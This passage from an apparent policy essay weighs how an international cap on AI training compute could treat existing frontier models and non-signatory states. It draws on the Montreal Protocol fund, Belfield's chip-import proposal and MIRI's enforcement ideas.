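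Direct payments have a better record of bringing in reluctant states. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay to replace chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the members created a fund for developing countries' costs. It had $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A levy on the profits of exempt models could pay for a similar fund, although it would not give any country its own model.

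The most thorough remedy is to apply a low cap to existing models too, so that owners have to retire any above it. Nobody would then have a legal head start, but the burden would fall unevenly. Most Chinese companies release their best models openly, 80,000 Hours notes, while the strongest American models are closed. Since nobody can recall open weights, American negotiators would be giving up their country's lead while many Chinese models remained in use.

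A compromise would be to retire only the closed models that are stronger than the best exempt open model. Longpre estimates that this would set the leaders back three to six months. It would also leave newcomers much closer to the strongest legal model than a full exemption would.

### States that stay outside

A state that does not sign can train above the cap if it has the chips. Scher and colleagues think a US-China agreement without global enforcement would fail once the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. MIRI adds that researchers could move to a non-signatory, members could secretly pay for work there, and its companies could undercut members that bear the cost of inspections.

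Exemptions can give states that resent a permanent ranking a reason to stay out of a licensing regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified safety rules be allowed to import advanced chips. Belfield concedes that critics could likewise call this an unfair division between states, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might object.

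He answers that chips give the members leverage. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. That second advantage would weaken under a cap, because the frontier would move more slowly and old chips would stay useful longer.

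MIRI would add import bans on AI services from non-members, then sanctions, and in extreme cases sabotage of a dangerous project. The Montreal Protocol had a milder trade penalty, banning imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, while its fund gave countries a reason to join. Sabotage would be much riskier, especially against a nuclear-armed state.

States outside the agreement are another argument for exemptions. If members retired every model above 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could download R1, train it further without limit and soon have better AI than any member could lawfully use. If members kept Heron, the outsider would first have to match a much stronger model, which would give members time to respond. Finke recommends a right to withdraw largely because of such outsiders, and members with strong exempt models would have less reason to withdraw.

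The members could also retire their strongest models but keep the weights in sealed storage, and restore them if an outsider began to catch up. The weights would still belong to the states that were ahead on the cut-off date, so the others would want a say in when to restore them.
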